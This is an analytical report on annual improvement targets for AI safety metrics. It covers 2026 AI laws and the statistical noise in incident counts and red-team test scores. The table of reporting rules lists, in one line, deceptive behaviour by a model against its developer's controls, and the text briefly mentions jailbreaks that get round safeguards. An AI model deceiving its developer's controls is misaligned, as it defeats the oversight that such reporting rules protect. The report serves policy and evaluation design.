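# Year-on-year improvement targets for AI safety metrics: design, statistical artefacts and alternatives

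## What an improvement target is and what AI law now requires

An improvement target is a rule that requires an organisation to improve a safety figure, such as an accident rate, an infection rate or a test score, by a stated amount over a stated period. The organisation has to beat its own earlier result, however good or bad that was. Governments have tried such rules on schools, hospitals, railways and roads. For artificial intelligence (AI), a target would require the companies that build the largest models to reduce, every year, either the harm those models do in use or the rate at which they misbehave in tests.

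### The five parts of a target

A complete rule has to specify five things. The first two are a metric, which is what is counted, and an exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Dividing the metric by the exposure gives a rate. The other three are a baseline (the earlier figure against which the regulator measures improvement), a required change, and a consequence for missing it. If any of the five is vague, two people can apply the rule to the same company and reach opposite verdicts.

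A hypothetical rule about harm in use could require each developer to cut its rate of serious incidents by at least 10% a year or pay a fine. The rate is the number of serious incidents its model causes in a calendar year, divided by the number of uses in millions. A developer with 40 incidents in 20 million uses has a rate of 2.0 per million, so its limit for the next year is 1.8. If use then grows to 50 million, the developer can have 90 incidents and still comply. Dividing by use avoids penalising a developer because its product is popular, but it also means that incidents can more than double under a rule that people will describe as a 10% cut.

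A second invented rule concerns tests. The regulator keeps a set of 2,000 prompts that try to draw a harmful answer out of a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. A developer's current model gives a harmful answer to 60 of them, or 3.0%. The next model must score at least a fifth lower, so it cannot go on sale if it gives more than 48 harmful answers. The exposure is the number of prompts, which the regulator chooses, whereas customers determine the exposure under the first rule. The baseline is an earlier model instead of an earlier year. A sales ban is also much heavier than a fine, so a wrong verdict would do more harm.

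### Underlying and observed rates

Both rules target a system's underlying rate of incidents or failures but measure its observed rate. The underlying rate is what the system would show over unlimited use under unchanged conditions, so nobody ever sees it. The regulator sees the observed rate, which is counted in one period or one test and equals the underlying rate plus chance. A fair coin has an underlying rate of one head in two, but ten tosses will quite often give seven heads, or three. Chance affects the prompt test too. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same 2,000 prompts might yield 60 harmful answers on Monday and 55 on Tuesday, and those prompts are only a sample of what users might type.

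In symbols, let r0 be the observed baseline rate, r1 the observed rate a year later and d the required change, which is 0.10 in the first rule. The developer passes if

r1 ≤ (1 − d) × r0.

The regulator wants to know whether the same inequality holds for the underlying rates, λ1 ≤ (1 − d) × λ0. The answer can differ from the one for the measured results, because chance affects both the new result and the baseline.

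Under a target that requires the observed incident rate to fall by 10% a year, chance can make a developer pass or fail wrongly. Suppose a developer has an underlying rate of 2.0 incidents per million uses in both years, with 20 million uses each year. It should expect about 40 incidents a year, but happens to count 44 in the first year and 37 in the second. Its observed rate falls from 2.2 to 1.85, below the limit of 1.98, so it passes without having improved (a false pass). A second developer with the same number of uses cuts its underlying rate from 2.0 to 1.8, the full improvement required. It happens to count only 37 incidents in the first year, which sets the limit at 1.665. In the second year it counts 36, exactly the number expected at its new underlying rate, but the resulting rate of 1.8 is above the limit, so it fails (a false failure). How often these errors occur depends largely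 on the number of incidents.

### The case for improvement targets

The case for such targets is stronger than that arithmetic suggests. Nobody has established how many serious incidents per million uses a society should accept from a general-purpose AI model, and a regulator that had to settle the question first might wait for years. With an improvement target, it can demand progress in the meantime. A rule that sets an acceptable level is much harder to apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable models, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Two competent assessors could easily reach very different conclusions under that definition.

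Fixed ceilings and improvement targets also differ in which developers they require to improve. Suppose one developer has 6 incidents per million uses and another has 1. A ceiling of 3 would require the first to halve its rate but would not require the second to improve, perhaps ever. A target of a 10% cut each year would require both to improve, to 5.4 and 0.9 in the first year. Over five years, the cuts would compound to about 41% without any new legislation, whereas a legislature would have to revise a fixed ceiling each time the technology overtook it.

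The weakest argument for improvement targets is probably that compliance is easy to check because the regulator only has to compare two rates. Somebody must first decide what counts as an incident, who does the counting and how much use there was, and a developer has an interest in all of those decisions. The argument that a regulator can set a target without knowing what level is safe also has a weakness, because such a regulator doesn't know when to stop requiring improvement. Even the safest developer would have to keep cutting its rate by another tenth each year.

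### What AI law requires late in 2026

Legislators have so far required developers to provide information and follow procedures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it every year and comply with it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months,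 of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes the act as similar to SB 53 but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports required. The guide also covers the EU's AI Act, whose safety requirements apply to companies with a model on the EU market that took at least 10^25 operations to train, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice sets out how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not signed and must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories were to follow the code from August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later.

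These regimes differ most in what a developer has to report and how quickly. The differences matter for any improvement target because a reportable event could be used as a metric.

| Regime | Events a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces); harm from a catastrophic risk; deceptive behaviour by a model against its developer's controls that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
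| RAISE Act (New York) | Much as in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Close to SB 53, but loss of control or unauthorised access to weights counts even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

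Requirements for outside evaluation have been harder to pass. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It reports that a duty to retain a third-party evaluator was added to the SB 53 bill in July 2025 but was absent from the final text. The first version of RAISE contained a similar duty, which was dropped after fierce opposition. Both laws now require only that developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315, which had been approved by June 2026, makes third-party evaluation compulsory. The EU AI Act does not, but signatories of the code commit to using independent evaluators for new models, and Kodama and Chen give the recommended period of access before release as at least twenty business days.

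California took another approach in SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026. According to the official digest, reproduced by the news outlet CalMatters (*SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations. These organisations have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. They will report each year to the agency and the legislature. The digest does not mention any requirement for developers to hire one.

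The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would go furthest. Large developers would pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might advance it without him, according to a Politico story cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would widen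 incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

### Whether any of these laws requires improvement

None of them appears to require a developer to improve a safety metric by a set amount each year. The chaptered text of SB 53 contains no such duty. Neither do the first seven sections of the FRONTIER Act's July 2026 text, which contain its reporting, audit and verification duties. For RAISE, Illinois' SB 315, the EU AI Act and its code, and SB 813, the conclusion rests on the guide, the comparison and the digest rather than the statutes. Summaries written for compliance staff and legislators are unlikely to have all omitted a provision as striking as a compulsory annual improvement, but this is an inference, and a lawyer advising a developer would want to check the statutes.

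Proposals that have not become law are similar to those that have. The measures CSIS identifies across its nine frameworks, both agreed and disputed, range from published frameworks and risk assessments to a shutdown switch that California considered and dropped. They do not include a required rate of improvement. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap for Congress that, according to Lau and colleagues, calls for compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. A think-tank paper may ask for measured annual improvement, but no proposal near enactment seems to.

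Two provisions come fairly close to an improvement target. Under the EU code, as Kodama and Chen note, a signatory need not engage an external evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". That wording implies an earlier model as a baseline, and the exemption is a consequence, but the rule requires no improvement, since a model that is no worse qualifies. The other provision is the correction procedure in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. A verification organisation lists the corrective actions it thinks necessary, the developer has fourteen days to answer, and within another seven the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether the answer is adequate. This procedure requires progress only up to an acceptable level, so a developer already at that level would owe nothing further, however its figures changed from year to year.

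A target can also gain legal force without a legislature adopting it. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to cut its harmful-answer rate by a fifth with each model, California's Attorney General could sue if it missed that target. However, the company could drop the promise at any time, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

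### Which laws would supply the data

A legislature that wanted to enact the first invented rule, on incidents per million uses, could borrow some of its parts from the regimes in the table. The metric is the easiest part to find, but California's version suits the rule poorly. SB 53 defines critical incidents so narrowly that most developers will presumably report none in most years, and a count of zero cannot be cut by 10%. The FRONTIER Act's definition would catch more events. The EU code's definition is the broadest in the table and would give the largest counts, which makes it the most usable of the three.

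The main gap in California's required reports is exposure, meaning how much people used the model. The incident report that the California Legislature prescribed has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The report that accompanies each new model covers release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. Without a measure of use in either report, a rise in incidents could mean that the model got worse or that people used it more. The FRONTIER Act has the same omission, but it would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security fix it by regulation, by adding an item for volume of use to the incident report.

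Only regulators would have a baseline. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly figures from 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymised and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office could therefore calculate one developer's incident rate if it knew the exposure, but a journalist or a rival could not check it. The federal bill takes the same approach, with a first report due by 1 January 2028. The definitions behind the figures may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change who counts as a frontier developer, and Trahan's wider reporting duties would increase the number of reported incidents on the day they took effect, even if no model had changed.

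The results that SB 53 requires developers to publish are of limited help with the second rule, on test prompts, because each developer assesses its models under a framework it wrote itself. Outside verifiers are more promising. An organisation that ran one fixed test on the same developer's models two years running would produce both a baseline and a result, and either SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act could lead to the creation of such organisations. However, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require licence applicants to show how their benchmarks will keep pace with the technology, and would have the Under Secretary revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Updating tests is sensible because old ones stop catching new failures, but each replacement also removes the baseline. A verifier working to an improvement target would therefore have to run the old and new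 tests side by side on the same model whenever it switched.

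## How much safety figures change by chance from year to year

The Poisson distribution is a standard model of how much the number of incidents in use can change by chance alone, and the binomial distribution is the standard equivalent for failures in a test.

### Chance in incident counts and test scores

The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that are individually rare, occur independently and have a constant underlying rate. If the expected count is μ, the probability of counting exactly k events is

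P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is the square root of the expected count, √μ. If a developer's expected count is 20 incidents a year, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the developer will count between 12 and 29 incidents in roughly 19 years out of 20. Larger counts vary less in proportion to their size. The standard deviation is 22% of the expected count at 20 incidents, 10% at 100 and about 3% at 1,000.

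If each of n prompts has probability p of drawing a harmful answer, the binomial distribution gives an expected count of np harmful answers and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The invented rule in the previous section used 2,000 prompts and a failure rate of 3%, which gives an expected count of 60 and a standard deviation of 7.6. To go on sale, the next model had to give no more than 48 harmful answers, only about 1.5 standard deviations below the expected count. If the regulator draws fresh prompts from the same source for each model, a model no safer than its predecessor passes about 11% of the time. The rule also keeps a model that really is a fifth safer off the market about half the time.

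The number of real incidents probably varies more than the Poisson formula implies, because incidents are not independent. One published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) can cause a dozen incidents in a week. If incidents came in batches of four, an expected 20 incidents would come from five events, and the standard deviation would be 4 × √5, or about 8.9, which is twice the Poisson figure.

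### A developer with 20 incidents a year

Take a developer with 10 million uses a year and an underlying rate of 2.0 incidents per million, so that it should expect 20 incidents. Use stays constant, which lets the regulator compare counts directly, and the target is a 10% cut. If N0 is the baseline count and N1 the count a year later, the developer passes when

D = N1 − 0.9 × N0 ≤ 0.

Suppose first that nothing changes. The expected value of D is 20 − 18 = 2. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 20 + 0.81 × 20 = 36.2, so the standard deviation is about 6.0. For the developer to pass, D must be at least 2 below its average, which is a third of a standard deviation. The probability of that is 37% using the normal curve, a good approximation for counts of this size.

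If the developer actually cuts its underlying rate by 10%, the expected value of N1 falls to 18 and the expected value of D falls to zero. D is then about as likely to be above zero as below it, so the developer passes only about half the time.

The same calculation gives the chance of passing for other changes and larger counts.

| Real change in the underlying rate | 20 baseline incidents expected | 100 expected | 500 expected |
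|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 26% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| No change | 37% | 23% | 5% |
| Falls by 10%, as required | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Falls by 20% | 64% | 78% | 96% |

With more incidents, the rule is much better at separating developers well short of the target from those well past it, but no better at classifying a developer that improves by exactly the required amount. Hill and DePascale (2003), in *Reliability of No Child Left Behind Accountability Designs*, made this point about American schools, which had to reduce the share of pupils below the required standard by 10% a year. A rule that applied the 10% to observed scores would misclassify about half of the schools that had truly achieved that reduction.

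### What it takes to detect a 10% cut

A regulator could instead ask whether a fall is too large to be likely by chance. In a one-sided 5% test, the regulator accepts that a developer has improved only if a fall at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time without real change. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

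To reach 80% power, the real difference between the two expected counts must be about 2.487 times the standard deviation of the difference. That number is the sum of 1.645, which cuts off the top 5% of a normal curve, and 0.842, which cuts off the top 20%. For a cut from μ to 0.9μ, the difference is 0.1μ and its variance is μ + 0.9μ = 1.9μ. Therefore

0.1μ = 2.487 × √(1.9μ), which gives μ = 2.487² × 1.9 / 0.1² ≈ 1,175.

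The regulator needs roughly 1,200 baseline incidents to detect a 10% cut reliably. The developer with 20 incidents a year would take almost 60 years to accumulate them. If the regulator ran the test on a single year's 20 incidents, it would detect a true 10% cut only about 9% of the time. Large improvements are far easier to detect, and about 37 baseline incidents would be enough for a halving of the rate.

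For test scores, the usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which set out standard statistical formulas for language-model evaluations. The variance of an observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n, and for two independent sets of prompts the variances add. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, the number of prompts needed each year is

n = 2.487² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.005² ≈ 22,400.

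Detecting a 10% cut in a 5% failure rate takes about 22,400 prompts a year, which yield about 1,120 failures. Precision depends on the number of failures, so the test has to grow as models become safer. At a failure rate of 0.5%, detecting the same percentage cut would take about 234,000 prompts a year.

### Several years and several metrics

The more years a target applies, the more likely it is that chance will cause a false failure in at least one of them. The annual results are not independent, because each year's count is also the baseline for the next. A count that is high by chance makes that year's change look worse and the next year's look better. If the counts are independent and Poisson with a constant mean μ, each annual change has a variance of 2μ. Successive changes share one count with opposite signs, so their covariance is −μ and their correlation is −0.5.

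This makes an unbroken run of passes very unlikely, even for a developer whose underlying rate falls by exactly the required 10% a year. Once adjusted for that decline, its annual counts all have the same expected value, and every order of them is about equally likely. To pass three years in a row, the developer needs four adjusted counts in falling order, which is one of 24 possible orders. The chance of this is about 4%, compared with 12.5% if each year's result were independent of the others.

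The negative correlation also makes consecutive failures rarer. The same developer has about a one in six chance of failing two years running, compared with one in four if the years were independent. If a regulator acted only after two successive misses, a developer with 20 incidents a year that made no improvement would escape action about two-thirds of the time.

Requiring improvement on several metrics at once also makes failure by chance more likely. With three independent metrics, a developer that improves by exactly the required amount on each would pass all three about one time in eight. The metrics will often move together, which makes chance failures somewhat less common. Hill and DePascale simulated schools with 50 pupils that truly raised the share meeting the standard from 50% to 55%. Under a lenient rule that required only some increase in the observed share, 34% of these schools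 failed when judged on one subject, and 49% failed when they had to improve in both reading and mathematics. The second figure would have been about 56% if results in the two subjects had been independent. Averaging the subjects into one score would have reduced these errors, but a good result in one subject could then hide a decline in the other.

### Injury rates in construction

Companies have long had the same problem with workplace injuries. American firms commonly judge contractors and managers by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses (broadly, those needing more than first aid) per 200,000 hours worked. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, took 15 years of monthly counts from ten construction companies, fitted a statistical model to each company's record,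 and tested how well past rates predicted later ones.

The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so Hallowell and colleagues call the rate "96-98% random". That figure doesn't measure the share of variation due to chance, because it depends on how close a prediction must come to count as correct. Their other main result, that past rates had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data, is more useful to a regulator. An AI developer would replace its models several times in those eight years.

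The dataset's reported size, 3.26 trillion worker-hours, cannot be right, because over 15 years it would mean about 109 million people working full time for ten companies. An error in the units might not change the pattern of variation, but it does weaken confidence in the data. The companies also belonged to the alliance that funded the research. The study found no association between injury rates and deaths, but deaths are rare enough that a real association could be hard to detect.

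The study calculates uncertainty from the Poisson model, without using that dataset. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has an observed rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. With five injuries in a million hours, the observed rate is the same and the interval is 0.43 to 2.34. Narrowing the interval to between 0.95 and 1.05 would take about 300 million hours, or about 1,500 injuries at that rate, which is roughly similar to the 1,200 incidents needed to detect a 10% cut.

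### Repeated runs of the same test

Language model test scores have further sources of noise. Most recent studies measure this noise within a single evaluation or between different models, so conclusions drawn from them about annual changes are partly inference.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt. It put 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is). An automated grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at a temperature of zero, where word choice should be almost deterministic, 5–12% did, partly because the grader was inconsistent. For one model, a single answer received the request's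 majority label 92.5% of the time.

These figures matter less for an improvement target than they seem to. When a regulator adds up the results from 2,000 prompts, many of the changes cancel out, and the binomial formula already allows for them if each prompt is a fresh, independent draw. Larsen also tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

A regulator can reduce the noise by running each prompt several times and using the same prompts every year. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to varying answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces the first, and reusing the questions reduces the second because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the next. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, if two models scoring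 around 50% each answer a different set of questions once, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Either method alone reduces that threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The gain from reusing prompts is uncertain for safety tests, because Wang used only tests whose questions have correct answers. If, for example, the results for each prompt had a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, reusing the prompts would halve the number needed from 22,400 to about 11,200.

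However, an improvement on reused prompts may not carry over to other prompts. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology of its work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Among the 22 frontier models it analysed, some pairs may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A developer could therefore show a real improvement on the regulator's 2,000 prompts while its users saw no clear change.

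### Prompt wording and clustered questions

Small changes in wording can move a score by more than a typical target requires. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests with typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single type of alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results, but this is an upper limit because each test ran only once, so the figure includes some of the model's own randomness.

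Larger models were also affected. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by roughly 2%. The invented safety rule requires a fall from 3.0% to 2.4%, or 0.6 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmful requests, but if wording affects those even half as much, a regulator that reformatted its prompts between years could easily produce or conceal the entire required improvement.

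The figure of 22,400 also assumes that the prompts are independent, and test writers rarely work that way. They usually write a modest number of templates and then vary each one, so a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates, the design effect is 3.4.

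At that level, the regulator's 2,000 prompts give only as much information as about 590 independent prompts. A model that had not improved would pass the invented test rule about 25% of the time instead of 11%, and detecting the fall from 5% to 4.5% would take about 76,000 prompts a year.

The design effect varies widely between tests. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. An extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a design effect of about 40. The whole test was only as precise as one with about 130 independent questions, so the margin of error on a score of 75% was 7.5 percentage points, instead of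 the 1.2 it would have been if all the questions were independent.

Comparing two models on the same questions often, but not always, weakens the effect. For nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median design effect of 1.88, but two of the pairs had values of 6.7 and 31.5. A regulator therefore can't safely apply the design effect from one comparison to another, and it can't always estimate the design effect well from its own data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and many evaluations draw their questions from only two to ten sources.

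### Automated graders

Because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers every year, evaluators usually have another model grade them. The choice of grader can change a safety figure more than the developer's work does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two older models under attack. Human labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the automated figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators all agreed on 928 responses, but most of the attacks that people judged successful were among the other 112. The success rate also depended on the scoring rule. On one grader's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

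Keeping the same grader every year avoids sudden jumps of this kind, but the measured change can still be inaccurate because false alarms can outnumber harmful answers when harmful answers are rare. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports that human labellers found harmful content in 146 of 5,000 decisions. The automated grader missed 76 of those and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones, so it flagged about 303 in total. If a developer then reduced harmful answers by a fifth and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the number flagged would fall by only about 4%. A developer that had met a 20% target would almost certainly be recorded as missing it, and testing more prompts would make that error even more likely.

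*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much of the uncertainty in a safety score comes from the grader. Three models graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its effect varied between graders, which added 12.4%. In this and a second application, standard errors that ignored such factors were 53–70% too small. The sample was small, and other graders might disagree less, but whatever the exact percentages, adding more prompts cannot average out a grader's bias.

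Asking the same grader to rate an answer again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that, on one test of answer checking, ten repeated ratings by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Using different graders works better. Messing projected that using three graders, each with three versions of the instructions, would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine gradings instead of one. Using five versions of the instructions and repeating each grading eight times would require 120 gradings for a further gain of only 5%.

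## Regression to the mean and why good performers appear to fail

A developer that reports unusually few incidents probably has a good model and some good luck. The luck won't carry over to the next year, so the developer's count will tend to rise even if nothing about the model changes. A developer with an unusually high count will tend to report a fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If an improvement target uses last year's count as the baseline, developers with good records will miss it too often and those with bad records will meet it too often.

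### Deriving the effect

Suppose again that use stays constant, and let λ be a developer's underlying count, the number of incidents a year to expect from its underlying rate. Its counts in two successive years are

N0 = λ + e0 and N1 = λ + e1,

where e0 and e1 are chance. Both average zero, and neither is related to the other or to λ. Across a group of developers, the variance of one year's counts is the variance of λ plus the variance due to chance. The two years have only λ in common, so their covariance is just the variance of λ. The best straight-line prediction of N1 from N0 has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance, and this slope is the reliability:

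R = Var(λ) / (Var(λ) + Var(e)).

If μ is the group mean, the prediction is

expected N1 = μ + R × (N0 − μ).

The best guess for a developer's figure next year is this year's figure if reliability is 1, and the group mean if reliability is 0.

The derivation doesn't involve any cause that pulls developers towards the average. *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* (Morton and Torgerson, 2003) describes how Francis Galton documented the same pattern in 1886 in the heights of 930 adult children and their parents. Tall parents tended to have children shorter than themselves, and short parents tended to have taller children.

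Reliability varies widely in practice. *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model* (Jones and Spiegelhalter, 2011) used public data to estimate it at 0.87 for infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* in 163 English hospital trusts, 0.60 for teenage conceptions in 352 English local authorities, and only 0.17 for deaths after heart bypass surgery in 37 New York hospitals. The surgery figure is low partly because New York's health department had carefully adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. Once an adjustment removes the differences that hospitals can't control, much of what remains may be chance. If an AI regulator adjusted incident rates for the riskiness of each developer's customers, reliability would probably fall too.

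### Ten incidents against thirty

Suppose a group of developers has underlying yearly incident counts with a mean of 20 and a variance of 20. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so chance adds another 20 to the variance on average, and the reliability of one year's count is 20/40, or 0.5. With no real change, a developer that reported 10 incidents should expect 20 + 0.5 × (10 − 20) = 15 next year, and one that reported 30 should expect 25.

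Working out how often each developer would pass takes a full probability distribution for next year's count. A common choice is the gamma-Poisson model, which Jones (2011), in *Hierarchical modelling of performance indicators*, applied to hospital infections and teenage conceptions. It assumes that underlying counts follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. With shape a and rate b, the curve has mean a/b and variance a/b², so a mean and variance of 20 require a = 20 and b = 1. After one year with N0 incidents, the distribution for that developer's λ becomes a gamma curve with shape 20 + N0 and rate 2. Its mean is (20 + N0)/2, which gives 15 and 25 again. Next year's count then follows a negative binomial distribution. Writing r for 20 + N0,

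P(N1 = k) = C(k + r − 1, k) × (2/3)^r × (1/3)^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Neither developer has changed, but their chances of meeting a required 10% cut are very different. The developer that reported 10 incidents must report no more than 9, and adding up the probabilities from 0 to 9 with r = 30 gives it a 12% chance of passing. The developer that reported 30 may report up to 27, and with r = 50 its chance is 67%.

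Real changes shift these odds less than one would hope. The 10-incident developer still passes only about 18% of the time if it cuts its underlying rate by the required 10%, and the 30-incident developer passes about half the time even if its underlying rate rises by 10%.

England's National Health Service (NHS) ran into this problem with hospital infections. In 2004 the health secretary called for bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, to halve by 2008, with a reduction every year in each hospital trust. In *Problems in assessing rates of infection with methicillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, Spiegelhalter (2005) objected that nobody could reliably tell whether an individual trust had met such a target, for reasons that included regression to the mean, chance variation and low statistical power. Under a later contract, trusts could be fined for missing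 a *C. difficile* target measured against the previous financial year's count, according to *Fairness of financial penalties to improve control of Clostridium difficile* (Walker, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2008). Medical Xpress summarised that paper's results in *Hospitals could be fined millions of pounds* (2008), reporting that a trust that truly reduced its risk as required still had a 50% chance of a fine each year and about a 95% chance of at least one fine over three years.

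The three-year figure matches the one-in-24 chance of three straight passes calculated earlier. This is also regression to the mean, but each trust regresses towards its own underlying rate, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing trusts with each other.

A longer baseline weakens the effect. If the regulator averages three years of counts, the chance variance falls from 20 to 20/3, and the reliability rises to 20/(20 + 6.67) = 0.75. A developer that averaged 10 incidents over those years should now expect 12.5, and one that averaged 30 should expect 27.5. Their chances of passing with no real change become 23% and 52%. These figures assume that each underlying rate stayed the same for three years, which is a strong assumption because the companies replace their models so often.

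The regulator can make a test more reliable by using more prompts. In the earlier example of a 2,000-prompt test, the average model gave 60 harmful answers, with a chance variance of about 58. If developers' underlying results had a standard deviation of 20 harmful answers, the reliability of one test would be 400/458, or about 0.87. Regression to the mean would then be mild, although grader errors and changes in wording could still distort the comparison.

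### Telling regression from real changes

A rise from 10 incidents to 15 could also mean that the developer's model got worse. We can't tell which explanation is right from two years of data on one developer, but we can from later years of data on a group. If the rise is only regression to the mean, developers that reported 10 incidents in one year should average 15 in the next year and 15 again in the year after that, because the effect of the first year's good luck disappears all at once. If the models really got worse, the increase would usually persist or continue, to 20 incidents and beyond.

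Safety may also be harder to improve when incidents are few, because the developer may have fixed the easy problems already. That would explain why its count stopped falling, but not why it rose back to 15. Regression to the mean also depends on distance from the group mean, not from zero, so a developer with 10 incidents should expect a fall in a sector that averaged 5.

Small counts do not explain the 12% either. Suppose the regulator knew that two developers' underlying counts were exactly 10 and 30, and set limits of 9 and 27. With no real change, the developer at 10 would pass 46% of the time and the developer at 30 would pass 33% of the time, because small counts vary more in proportion to their size. Chance would therefore favour the better performer if the baseline were known, but using an observed count as the baseline reverses the order.

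A regulator might also see the best developers reporting more incidents and the worst reporting fewer, and wrongly conclude that the sector was converging on mediocrity. Horace Secrist, a professor at Northwestern University, made this mistake in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933). According to Wainer (2000), the book used more than 200 charts and tables to show that the firms with the highest earnings were only slightly above average a decade later, while the poor performers had risen to just below average. Secrist took this as evidence of an important economic phenomenon, perhaps a cause of the Depression.

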